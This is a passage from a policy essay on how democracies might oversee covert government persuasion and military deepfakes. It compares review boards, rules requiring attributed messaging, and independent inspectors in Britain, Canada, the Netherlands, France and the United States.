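A senior director of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, would chair the board. The State, Treasury, Justice and Defense departments would each send a representative, and so would the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The board might also include someone from civil society with a security clearance, to represent the public. The president would have to approve any recommendation to use a deepfake, but could delegate that decision to the defence secretary or another senior official during a conflict.

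A review board would move decisions to more senior officials. The former White House lawyer said that once the president had approved a covert action finding, the CIA alone would decide whether to use deepfakes. Under section 1631, the defence secretary can already authorise clandestine military influence work without the president. One of the American military interviewees made a good case for involving the president, saying that presidents think about precedent while their subordinates concentrate on the objective.

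Presidential approval would also give objections from other departments more force. In the Philippine vaccine campaign, the military went ahead despite objections from State Department officials. If the board only advised the Pentagon, State could be overruled again. Under the CSIS plan, the president would at least have to hear its objections. The three men's later article makes the president's role less clear, because it describes the group itself deciding whether to go ahead.

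### When there are thousands of messages

Board members could watch every video in the genocide case before they voted, but they could not read everything written by the software SOCOM wants. The process for reviewing software flaws offers little guidance on such volumes. The government has said that it discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews, and if that held in 2023, the year's 39 disclosures imply only about forty cases. That process may soon face more work, since the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record concern among people who catalogue software flaws that AI tools are increasing the number reported.

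In a Lawfare podcast, *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Lostri, Byman and colleagues, 2024), the host, Lostri, doubted that the proposed committee could act quickly enough in a crisis. Byman conceded that the first cases might take months, but he expected members to then compare each proposal with one they had already approved and discuss only the differences. He pointed to the targeted killing of terrorist leaders, which began with the most senior officials examining each case and became a fairly efficient routine "for better or worse". The example supports him on speed, but it is also a warning, because members who approve fakes by comparing them with earlier ones may gradually lose the presumption against them.

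The better answer is to approve deceptive uses by class. The CSIS report allows for preapproved categories if deepfakes become common. This would work well for decoy documents or false orders to enemy troops, because board members can predict roughly what such a fake will contain. For automated replies, the board could settle the goal and most of the legal questions in advance, but, like a commander approving a plan, it would be approving the messages before they were written.

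Board members would have to attach limits to their approval, such as bans on impersonating real people or posting about medicine. A board would be better placed than a commander to choose those limits, because it would include officials from other departments, who would see dangers that a military planner might miss.

A board that reviewed only deepfakes would also miss many deceptions, including some that need no AI. During the Cold War, as Byman, Gao and colleagues recount, US intelligence sent forged letters to East Germany's trading partners, supposedly from its trade ministry, saying that it could take no more orders. The CSIS report's appendix counts AI-generated text as a deepfake, but most of its cases involve video, and it isn't clear that a true message from an invented person would need review. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, warns that concentrating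 on deceptive deepfakes can lead people to overlook other uses of AI in propaganda. When Lostri asked why the board should not cover deception by any method, Byman agreed that it could, and said he and his colleagues had chosen deepfakes because the technology was new and potentially powerful. The broader scope would give the board far more to review, but it makes more sense, since the damage to a government's credibility depends little on which tool its officials used.

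### Shared interests and secret mistakes

Some members of the software board have a professional reason to object, because their agencies defend computer networks. Even so, an aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained that the public cannot learn how often the agencies that attack networks outvote those that defend them. A deepfake board would have fewer members with such a reason to object. In the podcast, Byman said he was unsure who in government was responsible for protecting public faith in it, and that one of the hardest questions was "who should represent the American people".

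The outsider's seat is meant to fill that gap. Suppose security officials want a fake that shows a dictator persecuting a minority. In their later article, Byman and colleagues imagine a voting-rights organisation pointing out that members of the same minority in the United States would fear for their relatives and might lobby Congress on the basis of a lie. A health organisation might warn that a leak would make people less willing to believe the government about vaccines. A defence official could easily miss these good objections. But a single outsider, cleared by the government and unable to speak publicly, would be easy to outvote. The outsider would have more influence if they could send a written dissent to the president and the intelligence committees.

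Secrecy makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Subrahmanian expects the board to improve with experience and to study other governments' deepfakes. Most of the deepfakes it can study will be ones that someone detected, which reveal little about how often undetected ones succeed. The harm from fakes the board approves may appear only when one leaks, years after the members who approved it have left. Members could reduce the problem by writing down what they expect each operation to achieve and checking the results later, unlike the officials who disclose software flaws without recording whether anyone fixes them.

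Britain has added an outside check to its own process for handling software flaws. At GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, a panel of technical experts and a board that includes other departments decide which flaws to keep secret, starting from the view that disclosure is in the national interest. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers, inspects this process. Its inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and recommended changes to the decision process, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. IPCO's *The Equities Process* explains that the office inspected at the invitation of GCHQ's director until December 2022, when regulations gave the role a legal basis. An American deepfake board could accept similar inspections without revealing its cases to the public.

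No government appears to have set up a deepfake board, and nobody seems to have published a revised proposal in 2025 or 2026. The Modern War Institute at West Point observed that there had been little open debate about whether the US military should use deepfakes at all. The closest measure in the 2027 defence bills is the Senate's plan to write the Pentagon's AI review into law, which would leave the decision within a single department.

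## The case for open and attributed persuasion only

Even a careful review board would sometimes approve a fake. Other critics of secret influence would not let officials make that decision at all. In their view, a democracy should persuade people only in its own name, so a government should tell the audience the source of every message it writes or pays for.

Under a rule allowing only open and attributed persuasion, diplomats could still argue one side of a case, buy advertisements, broadcast into hostile countries and have AI write any number of posts, as long as audiences know who is addressing them. Overseers would enforce a ban instead of weighing the possible benefits of each deception against the harm it might do to people.

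An absolute version of the rule forbids hidden persuasion of anyone, at any time. A more moderate version lets armed forces deceive enemy combatants in war. Few writers defend either version in full, and most of the people whose work best supports the rule stop short of endorsing it.

### Speech that voters cannot attribute

The argument from accountability has three premises:

1. Citizens control what their government says mainly by voting and lobbying against speech they dislike.
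2. They can do this only when they know that the government is speaking.
3. A democratic government should not use a power for which its citizens cannot hold it to account.

Therefore, a democratic government should not hide that it is the source of a message.

The law professors Norton and Citron (2010) defend the second premise in *Government Speech 2.0* with a US Supreme Court case. The government made cattle producers pay for a national campaign with the slogan "Beef, It's What's for Dinner", and some of them sued because they thought it undermined their speciality products. The advertisements carried the line "Funded by America's Beef Producers", although the agriculture secretary could veto every word. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the majority ruled that the campaign was the government's own speech, because officials had set the message and approved the final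 wording. Citizens cannot use the First Amendment's free speech clause to challenge government speech, so the producers' remedy was political. Justice David Souter argued in dissent that this remedy does little good if officials hide their role from the voters who could punish them.

Norton and Citron agree with Souter. Including a line that named the Department of Agriculture would have been almost no burden, and the majority never explained why officials should be free to leave it out. Private pamphleteers have a right to anonymity because self-expression is part of their liberty. A government has no such liberty, so Norton and Citron conclude that it has no interest in speaking anonymously. They were writing about blogs, Twitter and the State Department's embassy in the virtual world Second Life, but thought the government's duty to identify itself should not vary with the technology.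 On that reasoning, the duty would also cover posts written by software.

Their claim is harder to apply abroad, where a government may want to hide its role because the message works better without its name. Legislators can also question officials on the voters' behalf, as they do about spying, but a committee member who objects to a secret campaign usually can't tell the voters about it. The argument concerns only what citizens know, so it would not rule out a government deceiving foreigners for two years, then publishing everything and letting its voters judge. That would be far better than permanent secrecy, though an election might take place before the voters found out.

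Voters also need someone to find the hidden campaigns. Balkin (2020) argues in *Three Concepts of Propaganda and the U.S. Constitution* that courts can do little about most government propaganda, which leaves voters and the journalists who inform them to deal with it. The Senate's Church Committee reached a similar view in *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), calling "a free and vigorous press" a free country's strongest defence against propaganda of any kind. It added that America could best answer propaganda abroad by letting its reporters work without the damage to their credibility that comes from using journalists covertly. The CIA partly acknowledged this danger that year by restricting its paid ties with journalists.

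On this view, a government that secretly plants stories weakens the press, which it will need when a rival does the same. Balkin warned, however, that newspapers were running short of money and that politicians were teaching their supporters to distrust reporters. A weaker press is less able to rebut foreign propaganda, but it is also less likely to catch its own government's. The Church Committee did not recommend ending covert action altogether.

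### The cost of getting caught

The argument from credibility is a prediction about consequences:

1. A democracy's open statements persuade only people who believe it.
2. Some of its hidden operations will come to light.
3. When they do, people become less willing to believe its open statements, including the true ones.
4. In the long run, this loss outweighs what the hidden operations achieve.

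Therefore, a democracy should persuade openly, even when hiding would work better that day.

Bjola (2018), in *The Ethics of Countering Digital Propaganda*, describes moral authority as the asset at risk. He treats it as a form of power because other people give priority to the arguments of a state that has it. His example is the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer, and his daughter in England in 2018. British officials set out their case against Russia carefully, invited Moscow to offer a credible explanation, and won the support of their allies. A fresh scandal over British fake accounts would probably have helped the Russian side a great deal. Bjola warns that a state fighting disinformation will undercut itself if it uses similarly misleading tactics.

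The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which has the least evidence behind it. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that the military-linked network of fake accounts that researchers revealed in 2022 had failed to gain traction and quickly became an embarrassment. That is a clear loss, but it is one case. Operations that nobody discovers don't damage credibility, and outsiders can't measure their benefits. Openness also has a drawback because, as Bjola notes, audiences already view official communication with suspicion, especially when it comes from a foreign government.

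Bjola doesn't argue for a ban. When disinformation attacks are frequent and great harm is reasonably certain, he would allow offensive measures against the perpetrators and the decision-makers behind them, even at some risk to other people. His model is a joint operation by the European Union, Canada and the United States against Islamic State's media outlets. A government could shut down such outlets without pretending to be anyone else. His reasoning supports a strong presumption against deception, much like the one Byman and colleagues wanted their board to apply.

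A firm rule could still protect credibility better than a presumption. If a government is known to lie only when the stakes are high, people have most reason to doubt it in a crisis, when it most needs them to believe it. A rule without exceptions would remove that doubt, but only if foreigners could tell that the government kept to it.

### What a government owes foreign readers

The argument from autonomy would hold even if no operation were ever exposed:

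1. Everyone has a right to form opinions without being manipulated.
2. The right does not depend on nationality.
3. Hiding the source of a political message manipulates its readers, because it withholds a fact they would use to judge it.

Therefore, a government wrongs foreign readers when it hides that it is speaking to them.

International human rights monitors supply the first two premises. Irene Khan, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, wrote in a 2022 UN report that freedom of opinion is absolute, even during armed conflict. In October 2025, free-expression monitors from the UN and from regional bodies for Europe, the Americas and Africa applied the same right to AI in their *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They called on public authorities not to use AI to spread disinformation or propaganda, and on states not to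 build or deploy AI that clearly undermines freedom of expression, whether at home or abroad. They listed the power to "suppress dissenting views" among the dangers of personalised AI persuasion, and SOCOM had said it wanted to buy a very similar capability.

The declaration is not binding, and it allows governments to use AI openly to inform people. Its ban on "propaganda" would be very broad if the word covered every one-sided official message. A rule requiring attribution is narrower and easier to defend.

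The third premise is the most open to criticism, because a hidden source can tell the truth. DiResta found few factual errors in the Entorno Diario articles she checked. The Church Committee found that the CIA had published or subsidised well over 200 books in 1967 alone, and the committee's examples of the programme's output included T. S. Eliot's work in Russian translation. Russian readers who enjoyed the poems lost little by not knowing who had paid for them. *The Penkovskiy Papers* (1965) is more troubling. People who knew they were working for the CIA wrote the book from real case materials, but even the publisher was unaware of the government's interest, so readers could not allow for the agency's motives in deciding what to include.

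Supporters of the rule have a good answer to this objection. Officials usually hide the source because they expect readers to trust the message less if they know the source, so the officials themselves believe that it matters to readers' judgement. The answer fails when officials hide the source for another reason, such as to keep readers out of prison.

### Audiences under censorship

Only sources that hide their origin may be able to reach people in a police state. A censor will probably block an openly American website first, and the police may arrest anyone who passes on an American pamphlet. If the rule cuts these people off from accurate news, it harms the readers whose autonomy it is meant to protect.

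The history of Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty suggests that a rule requiring open and attributed persuasion need not stop a government from reaching people in censored countries. The CIA set up the two stations in the 1950s to influence people behind the Iron Curtain, and concealed its role. In the early 1970s the government moved them to a public board and funded them through the State Department, and they kept broadcasting to the same region. A government can hide how a message gets past the censor without hiding who paid for it. The United States could smuggle in memory cards, keep changing a site's address and protect the names of local contributors, while stating in the programme that it provides the funding.

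Radio is a favourable example because people can listen alone. A label is more dangerous on material that people must carry or share, and it may discredit local dissidents whom the regime already calls foreign agents. A government that followed the rule would sometimes have to stay silent or send the material through a truly independent group.

The philosopher Cécile Fabre makes a more radical case for secrecy in *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion* (2018). She argues that people have no right to use their votes to authorise mass human rights violations. A foreign government may therefore be justified in interfering in their election, in some cases through disinformation or even vote tampering. She compares such voters to a man who lends a baseball bat to someone who has said he will assault a third person with it. A bystander who stops the loan doesn't wrong the lender.

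If Fabre is right, preventing atrocities can override foreign readers' claim not to be manipulated. But her argument covers only grave abuses, so it would not justify a secret campaign about Chinese loans or vaccines. She also concedes that disinformation might cause so much distrust in elections that it would do more long-term harm than sanctions or even a very quick war. Supporters of an absolute rule must accept that it would forbid a lie that could stop a massacre. If they add an exception for such emergencies, somebody has to decide what counts as one, and they would again need something like a review board.

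### Rivals who will not abstain

William Marcellino's case for answering Chinese and Russian AI campaigns at scale supports producing more messages, but not disguising who sent them. Software could answer thousands of false posts under the US embassy's name. Disguised replies might persuade more people, but that is a separate claim that experiments can test.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, rejects the idea that such software is merely defensive. She told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin", so a military that acquired the software to counter its adversaries could use it as they do. SOCOM's document supports her view, because the critics its software would target could include a local journalist who had correctly worked out where the American messages came from. A rule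 that permitted only "defensive" persuasion would be easy to stretch, but a duty to identify the source applies no matter who started the argument.

Khlaaf also warned that outsiders can hijack AI agents, which might then produce material that nobody intended. Labels would make such failures more embarrassing because the posts would go out in the government's name. The risk of embarrassment is a drawback of openness, but it would also give officials a strong reason to test the software properly.

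A recent State Department cable shows where the rule would apply today. *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’* (Satter, 2026) reports that the secretary of state told diplomats to work with military psychological operations units and told embassies to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders. The Guardian, quoted in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* (Uren, 2026), described this as a way to make American-funded narratives feel local. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) is more favourable, noting that embassies have useful local relationships and that psychological operations staff have supported them for decades, including in Colombia. The attribution rule would allow all of this cooperation but require paid influencers to tell their followers about the payment.

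Uren adds that Rubio had closed the State Department's counter-propaganda office a year earlier, and that the administration had cut funding for Voice of America, Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe. A government's claim that open persuasion cannot compete would be more convincing if it had first fully funded open persuasion.

### Deceiving soldiers in war

In Andrew Lohn's example of a raid, foreign soldiers are led to expect American forces by helicopter from the east on Wednesday morning, when the Americans are coming by boat from the west on Tuesday night. The law of war has long allowed such ruses. An absolute ban on hidden persuasion would forbid them, which is very hard to defend because a commander would still be allowed to shoot the soldiers.

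The arguments for openness have little force against a military ruse like this one. Voters already know that armies deceive their enemies, and they can learn the details once the raid is over. Enemy troops don't rely on American announcements about where the next attack will come, so a ruse does little damage to trust. The soldiers can also lawfully be attacked, which is much worse than being lied to, and the lie is about a boat rather than their political opinions. The moderate version of the rule is therefore better, provided the exception stays small.

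A case from April 2026 shows how small the exception could be. While American forces were rescuing an airman stranded in Iran, the CIA reportedly planted a story that they had already found him and were taking him out of the country by land. Uren calls this a perfect example of military deception, because it had a specific military purpose and was confined to the area of operations. He finds it difficult to imagine how it could have harmed civilians. There may have been some risk to them, since a false report about a road journey gives soldiers a reason to stop and search cars. Still, the example suggests that the exception should depend on a deception's target and purpose, whichever agency carries it out.

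Civilians need protection even when they are not the target. Khan's report for the United Nations describes how false information about fighting, troop movements or safe areas can lead people into danger. She also argues that human rights law still applies in war and can restrict some kinds of manipulation that the law of war permits. The exception would cover a false order sent over an enemy unit's radio, but not a false evacuation notice on public social media, even if it was meant to confuse the enemy.

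### Enforcing the rule

To ban hidden persuasion of civilians, Congress would have to change the law so that neither a presidential finding nor the defence secretary's authority under section 1631 could permit it. US spending law already restricts agencies from hiding their authorship of material aimed at Americans, so the idea has some precedent.

Officials would also need to know which messages count as the government's. The majority's test in the beef case would work well. A message is the government's if officials set its overall content and approve the final version, whoever's name appears on it. A newspaper that receives a grant but chooses its own stories is speaking for itself. The law should also require outlets to disclose government money, so that agencies can't avoid the rule by paying friendly outlets and leaving the wording to them.

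The label would have to appear where people see the message, be written in their own language, and name the department responsible. Al-Fassel's About page would not meet this standard, because it doesn't mention the military and few people who see a promoted post will look for the page. Agencies would keep a register of their sites, accounts, contractors and paid influencers. For wartime deceptions, they would record the target, the military purpose and the end date in advance, then publish the record when it was safe.

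Inspectors could check for a label much more easily than for manipulation. A post either names its source or does not, and payment records can show who the source was. Two honest reviewers might never agree on whether a true but frightening message, written for one anxious reader, is manipulative. No simple test would detect a slant like Entorno Diario's, which lay mostly in the choice of facts. This advantage is greater with automated systems, because ordinary code can block any unlabeled post, and an inspector can test that code and search the logs without reading every conversation.

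But a labelled message can still manipulate people. An openly American chatbot could study a person's fears and exploit them, which was one of the concerns behind the monitors' 2025 declaration. The rule would therefore do more for accountability than for autonomy. Inspectors could easily check the accounts they knew about, but an agency that meant to break the rule would leave an account off the register. The people most likely to find it would be inspectors with the power to read the agency's secret payment records.

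## The case for independent inspectors with access to secret programmes

An inspector who could read secret payment records might make a complete ban on hidden persuasion unnecessary. On this view, a government may sometimes hide that it is the source of a message, for instance to get accurate news past a censor, but only if someone outside the agency running the campaign can read the whole file and report on it. Citizens can appoint an inspector to judge campaigns they don't know about, much as shareholders rely on an auditor to examine accounts they will never see.

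Legislators who receive a notice within 48 hours learn only what the department chooses to tell them, and review board members see a proposal written by officials who want it approved. An inspector can compare those documents with what the operators did. If a notice mentioned only "engagement with online audiences", the inspector could find out whether soldiers or software wrote the replies. Most inspectors arrive after the messages are out, so the case for them relies heavily on deterrence, the expectation that officials will be more careful about what goes into a file if they expect an outsider to read it.

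### What existing inspectors can do

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee consists of nine members of the Commons and the Lords, whom the prime minister nominates after consulting the leader of the opposition. Britain also has an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who works with other judges and a staff of inspectors. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), created in 2019, has a few appointed members and a professional staff. The Dutch review committee, CTIVD, checks whether the country's civilian and military intelligence services obey the law. American inspectors general work inside the departments they inspect but also report to Congress.

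| Body | Remit | Access and power to compel | Power to stop | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Security Committee (UK) | Listed intelligence and security bodies | Can require information from those bodies, except on current operations; ministers can withhold some material; cannot summon witnesses | None | Reports to Parliament after the prime minister has checked them for secrets |
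| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Public bodies' use of surveillance, hacking, informants and similar powers | Officials must provide whatever information the commissioner requires | Judges can refuse to approve many warrants | Annual report, from which the prime minister can remove sensitive parts |
| NSIRA (Canada) | Any federal department's activity related to national security or intelligence | All records except cabinet confidences; can summon witnesses when investigating complaints | None | Annual report to Parliament; edited versions of individual reviews |
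| CTIVD (Netherlands) | The two intelligence services | Direct access to their systems; can question witnesses under oath | Binding orders in complaints and, since 2024, in some cyber investigations | Public reports, which ministers send to parliament with a response; secret annexes |
| Inspectors general (US) | Their own department or the intelligence community | Internal records and subpoenas for documents, though the head of the department can block some inquiries | None | Reports to Congress twice a year, with public versions of many |

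None of these bodies was designed to oversee persuasion. The British commissioner's veto looks the strongest, but it applies only to intrusive techniques. An agency needs a warrant to hack a phone but may not need one to buy advertisements and post under an invented name. The commissioner could therefore inspect how an agency stole the private emails it planned to leak but have no say over a campaign built entirely from public material.

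Dutch inspectors mainly check whether the services acted lawfully, so a lawful but reckless campaign could pass review. Canada's NSIRA can also consider whether a department used its powers reasonably and only where necessary. This broader standard suits influence work better because few laws forbid misleading posts aimed at foreigners.

The Intelligence and Security Committee can examine policy and spending as well as law. However, its *Statements* acknowledge that it may have no right to demand information about current operations, though ministers have let it examine them on numerous occasions. A military raid ends quickly, but a news site with a hidden sponsor can run for ten years, and officials could call it a current operation throughout.

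### American inspectors general after the dismissals

US inspectors general have wide access to records but little protection from the president, who can dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without doing so. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She did not reinstate the inspectors, reasoning that the president could give the notice and dismiss them again.

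To protect national security, the defence secretary can stop an inspector general's inquiry into operational plans or intelligence, although the inspector general must then tell Congress. This power could easily cover an inquiry into a clandestine influence campaign.

The offices are still working. The inspector general of the intelligence community, who reviews programmes across the spy agencies, logged 1,177 new contacts and 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026, according to IC OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). The inspector general, Christopher Fox, wrote that his office had worked closely with the director of national intelligence to address "critical gaps", including its need for authority to conduct criminal investigations, and he thanked the director and the president for their support. A busy office with cordial relations could be independent or compliant, and the figures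 don't show which. In 2026 American inspectors general keep most of their formal powers, but they know that the president has unlawfully removed some of their colleagues and that the court did not reinstate them.

Congress is considering a modest improvement for insiders. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a section that would give inspectors general seven days to provide security guidance to a whistleblower who intends to contact the intelligence committees. An analyst worried about a network of fake accounts could then quickly learn how to report it without breaking secrecy rules. The change would help most where the inspector general could not safely pursue the case alone.

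### Influence work outside the listed agencies

Legislators usually define an inspector's remit by agency, because spying used to happen in a few known places. But an army unit, a foreign ministry or a technology department can do influence work without a spy agency, using a contractor and an advertising budget.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee works from a list in a memorandum agreed with the prime minister in 2013. It now oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ, Defence Intelligence, the National Cyber Force, two Cabinet Office bodies and the Home Office's Homeland Security Group. The National Cyber Force, a joint military and intelligence organisation, is the most relevant to persuasion. In a 2023 paper it described a "doctrine of cognitive effect", meaning online operations that change how adversaries see their situation and what they do. Ministers added it to the committee's remit by letter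 in 2020, so it can be very easy to close a gap in oversight when ministers want to.

In 2018 the UK government adopted the Fusion Doctrine, which spread national security work across departments that had done little of it before. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2023) names six teams the committee wanted to add to its remit, including the Counter Disinformation Unit in the technology department and an intelligence policy team in the Foreign Office. Speaking as the committee's chair, Lewis told the Commons in *National Security Bill* that the disinformation unit fell outside the remit only because it was not listed there.

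That unit, now called the National Security Online Information Team, is the clearest test of a remit based on agencies. It monitors online discussion and flags posts to social media companies. Nothing in the public record shows that it runs persuasion campaigns. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said its purpose was to identify and understand "information threats to UK audiences". But flagging can affect political debate. The unit had flagged posts by senior Conservative, Labour and Green politicians that criticised government policy but contained no factual errors, according to Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government's rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* (2024).

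When the Liberal Democrat peer Paul Strasburger asked why the committee did not oversee the team, Viscount Camrose, then a technology minister, replied that ministers were mainly responsible for scrutinising it. He said the team looked for large-scale manipulation, generally by foreign states, and called the idea that it pursued the government's critics "categorically false". He also resisted regular reports to Parliament, because openly sharing national security information might help hostile states.

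Camrose's worry about secrecy is a fair reason not to publish the team's work, but it is also the best argument for letting the committee see it. Parliament created the committee to examine matters too secret for open debate, and its members have secure offices and vetted staff. If ministers say the team does national security work, they can't easily argue that it falls outside the national security committee's remit.

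The government says other committees can do the job. In a December 2023 statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), it said that classification was no reason to withhold material from parliamentary committees and that it had agreed ways of sharing sensitive information. A technology committee could ask about the team, but the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) points out that ordinary select committees lack the computer systems, storage and vetted staff to handle secret material routinely. They could read a document that officials chose to bring, but would struggle to search several years of files.

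The same gap could matter more for real persuasion work. The UK government's *Annual Review Summary (22/23)* covers a programme against Islamic State propaganda, in which partners produced communications to "challenge and undermine violent extremism". The Foreign Office led the programme, with the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office. The committee's list omits the Foreign Office and includes only parts of the other three, so the committee's access would depend on which part of which department held the relevant papers.

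The Dutch had a similar problem in 2020, when journalists found that an army unit, the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, had been gathering information about people in the Netherlands during the pandemic. The unit belonged to neither intelligence service, so CTIVD's strong powers did not cover it. An independent commission later concluded that the army had no legal basis for the work.

### The 2025 dispute over Defence Intelligence

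Even a body on the list may not tell its overseers what they need to know. In February 2022 a British defence official mistakenly sent out the details of Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. The government obtained a superinjunction, a court order that stopped the press from reporting either the leak or the order itself. The Independent reported that members of the committee first heard of the leak when the court lifted the order in July 2025.

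The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) then used its statutory powers to require the government to immediately hand over assessments by Defence Intelligence and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary at the time of the leak, suggested on the radio that Defence Intelligence dealt with the committee voluntarily. The committee replied the same day that "there is nothing voluntary about it", because the Justice and Security Act 2013 gives it oversight by law.

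The committee was right about the law, but Wallace's mistake is worrying because he ran the department for four years. Although the affair had nothing to do with persuasion, it shows that a right to demand records is weak when inspectors don't know there is something to ask for. A better law for influence work would require departments to report every new hidden operation to the inspector without being asked, as the Pentagon must report its plans to Congress.

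A reorganisation since then may extend the committee's reach a little. The Ministry of Defence's *UK launches new Military Intelligence Services as hostile threats surge* announced that all defence intelligence units, including those of the army, navy and air force, would join one organisation. If that organisation counts as Defence Intelligence under the memorandum, the committee gains oversight of several more units without a change to the list. Army units that do information work but are not classed as intelligence, such as 77th Brigade, could still fall outside the committee's oversight.

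### A remit that follows the activity

NSIRA can review any activity by a federal department that relates to national security or intelligence, so a Canadian minister could not prevent it from reviewing such a team by moving the team to the technology department. Britain's committee now wants a similar power to oversee all the government's intelligence and security activities, and wants the memorandum to make clear that its list of bodies is not exhaustive.

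NSIRA has published less on influence work than its remit allows. Its closest published review concerns the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, which may conduct online operations to "influence" the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreigners. NSIRA examined how ministers approved such operations. It found that the applications lacked enough detail for ministers to appreciate the scope of the classes of activity they were approving, and that the approvals did not define the techniques and targets precisely enough. This is a serious concern for any proposal to approve automated persuasion by class, and it took an outside reviewer with access to the files to identify it.

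But that review covered cyber operations in general, most of which may have involved no persuasion. NSIRA does not appear to have published a review of any Canadian persuasion campaign, including the military's pandemic plans. A function-based remit allows inspectors to examine influence work, but they still have to choose it over many other subjects.

The definition also has to name the right function. Officials could reasonably say that a disguised campaign about vaccines or migration was a matter of public health or border policy, not national security. For persuasion, a safer definition would cover any work by or for a government body that tries to influence an audience while hiding the government's role. The words "or for" would include contractors and paid influencers. An inspector would still need the Canadian wording to cover the National Security Online Information Team, because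 that team monitors and flags content.

### France's published rules

An inspector can tell the public whether a secret programme complied with a published rule without revealing its details. That is more definite than calling the programme "appropriate", which the public would have to take on trust.

France has published rules of this kind. In October 2021 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, released the public parts of a military doctrine on online influence operations. In connection with military operations abroad, French forces may detect and counter hostile propaganda, support their own communications and deceive an adversary. They may not conduct influence operations on French territory. Parly also said they would not destabilise a foreign state through information operations, for example by targeting its elections.

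Inspectors could check most of this in practice. Advertising records show which countries a campaign paid to reach, though this territorial check would be hardest for French-language posts aimed at West Africa, because people in France can read them too. The dates and subjects of posts would show whether accounts became active before a foreign vote, and each campaign should match a military operation that somebody had ordered. Compliance with the American law is much harder to check, because section 1631 lets the defence secretary authorise clandestine influence to defend US "interests", and almost any campaign could be said to do that.

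France's doctrine on military influence binds the armed forces but not the foreign intelligence service, ministers could revise it, and the meaning of "destabilise" is open to considerable dispute. It also did not create an outside inspector or give anyone new powers to check compliance. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands have inspectors, but no public rule on persuasion as specific as France's for them to apply.

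### Capture, small staffs and ignored reports

People who spend years reading secret files may come to see the world as the agencies do. They depend on officials for explanations as well as documents, and the Institute for Government notes that Britain's committee relies on the government for its information. Members also can't check their impressions with outsiders. Direct access to computer systems, as in the Netherlands, reduces this dependence because inspectors can search for material that officials haven't offered. Fixed terms and staff recruited from outside the agencies also help.

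Britain's committee has shown little sign of capture. Its 2023 report on China criticised the slow pace of government policy, and its chair at the time mocked the official response. But the government has been able to weaken it through its staffing and budget. The committee's staff are employees of the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees. Between 2013 and the 2024–25 financial year, its authorised staff fell from about 15 to 9 and its budget from £1.84 million to £1.425 million, while annual spending by the bodies it oversees rose by £3 billion. In 2022–23 its budget was less than 0.04% of spending from the main intelligence account. Members say that these and other problems at times left them unable to perform their legal functions. The chair, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards on the committee's independence, according to The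 Record's *British intelligence facing 'oversight crisis' from government interference*.

Relations have since improved. In July 2025 members met the prime minister for the first time in over ten years, which Beamish called "a very positive reset" in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice Following the Committee's Meeting with the Prime Minister* (2025). By April 2026 the Cabinet Office had agreed to the extra money and staff the committee wanted and was reviewing the memorandum, according to an answer by the minister Dan Jarvis in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). He added that both the committee and the prime minister would have to agree to any change. The prime minister can therefore still decide which parts of the government the committee may see. Parliament could end that arrangement by putting the remit and a minimum budget into law.

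Britain has safeguards against excessive redaction. Agencies must explain how publishing a passage would cause damage, and if the committee rejects a request, the head of the agency may have to argue the case in person. Asterisks show readers where text is missing. But the process is very slow. Members finished their report on Iran in November 2023, and officials were still checking it in March 2025, partly because an election had intervened. A report on an influence campaign might appear long after the campaign had changed its methods. Meanwhile, inspectors could publish some basic figures every year that would reveal little to an enemy, such as the number of hidden operations, how many used false identities and how many broke a rule.

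The most serious objection is that governments can ignore a critical report. British committee members spent years asking for a change that needed only an exchange of letters. A legal duty to reply publicly within a set time, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation, would make reports harder to ignore, but ministers could still refuse to act on them.

Inspectors could instead have the power to stop an operation. But an inspector who may halt a campaign and lets it continue has in effect approved it, and may later be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake. The Dutch model seems a reasonable way to limit this power. Since 2024, CTIVD has been able to order the services to stop unlawful conduct in certain cyber investigations, and the government can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. A similar power over persuasion would let inspectors halt an operation that broke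 a specific rule, such as a ban on targeting citizens, and leave ministers to answer for campaigns that were merely unwise.

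## Did overseers find the covert programmes that went wrong?

Inspectors, legislators and review boards can stop a covert campaign only if they know about it. This section examines five programmes aimed at foreign audiences: the CIA's secret work with journalists, a GCHQ unit that spread deceptive material online, a network of fake pro-Western accounts, the US military's messages attacking Chinese vaccines, and an Israeli firm's AI-written comments to American lawmakers. In every case, journalists, a leaker, researchers or technology companies told the public the essentials before any official overseer did. But in the two American military cases, the fake accounts and the vaccine messages, officials who could have stopped the messages heard complaints long before the public did.

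### The CIA's journalists

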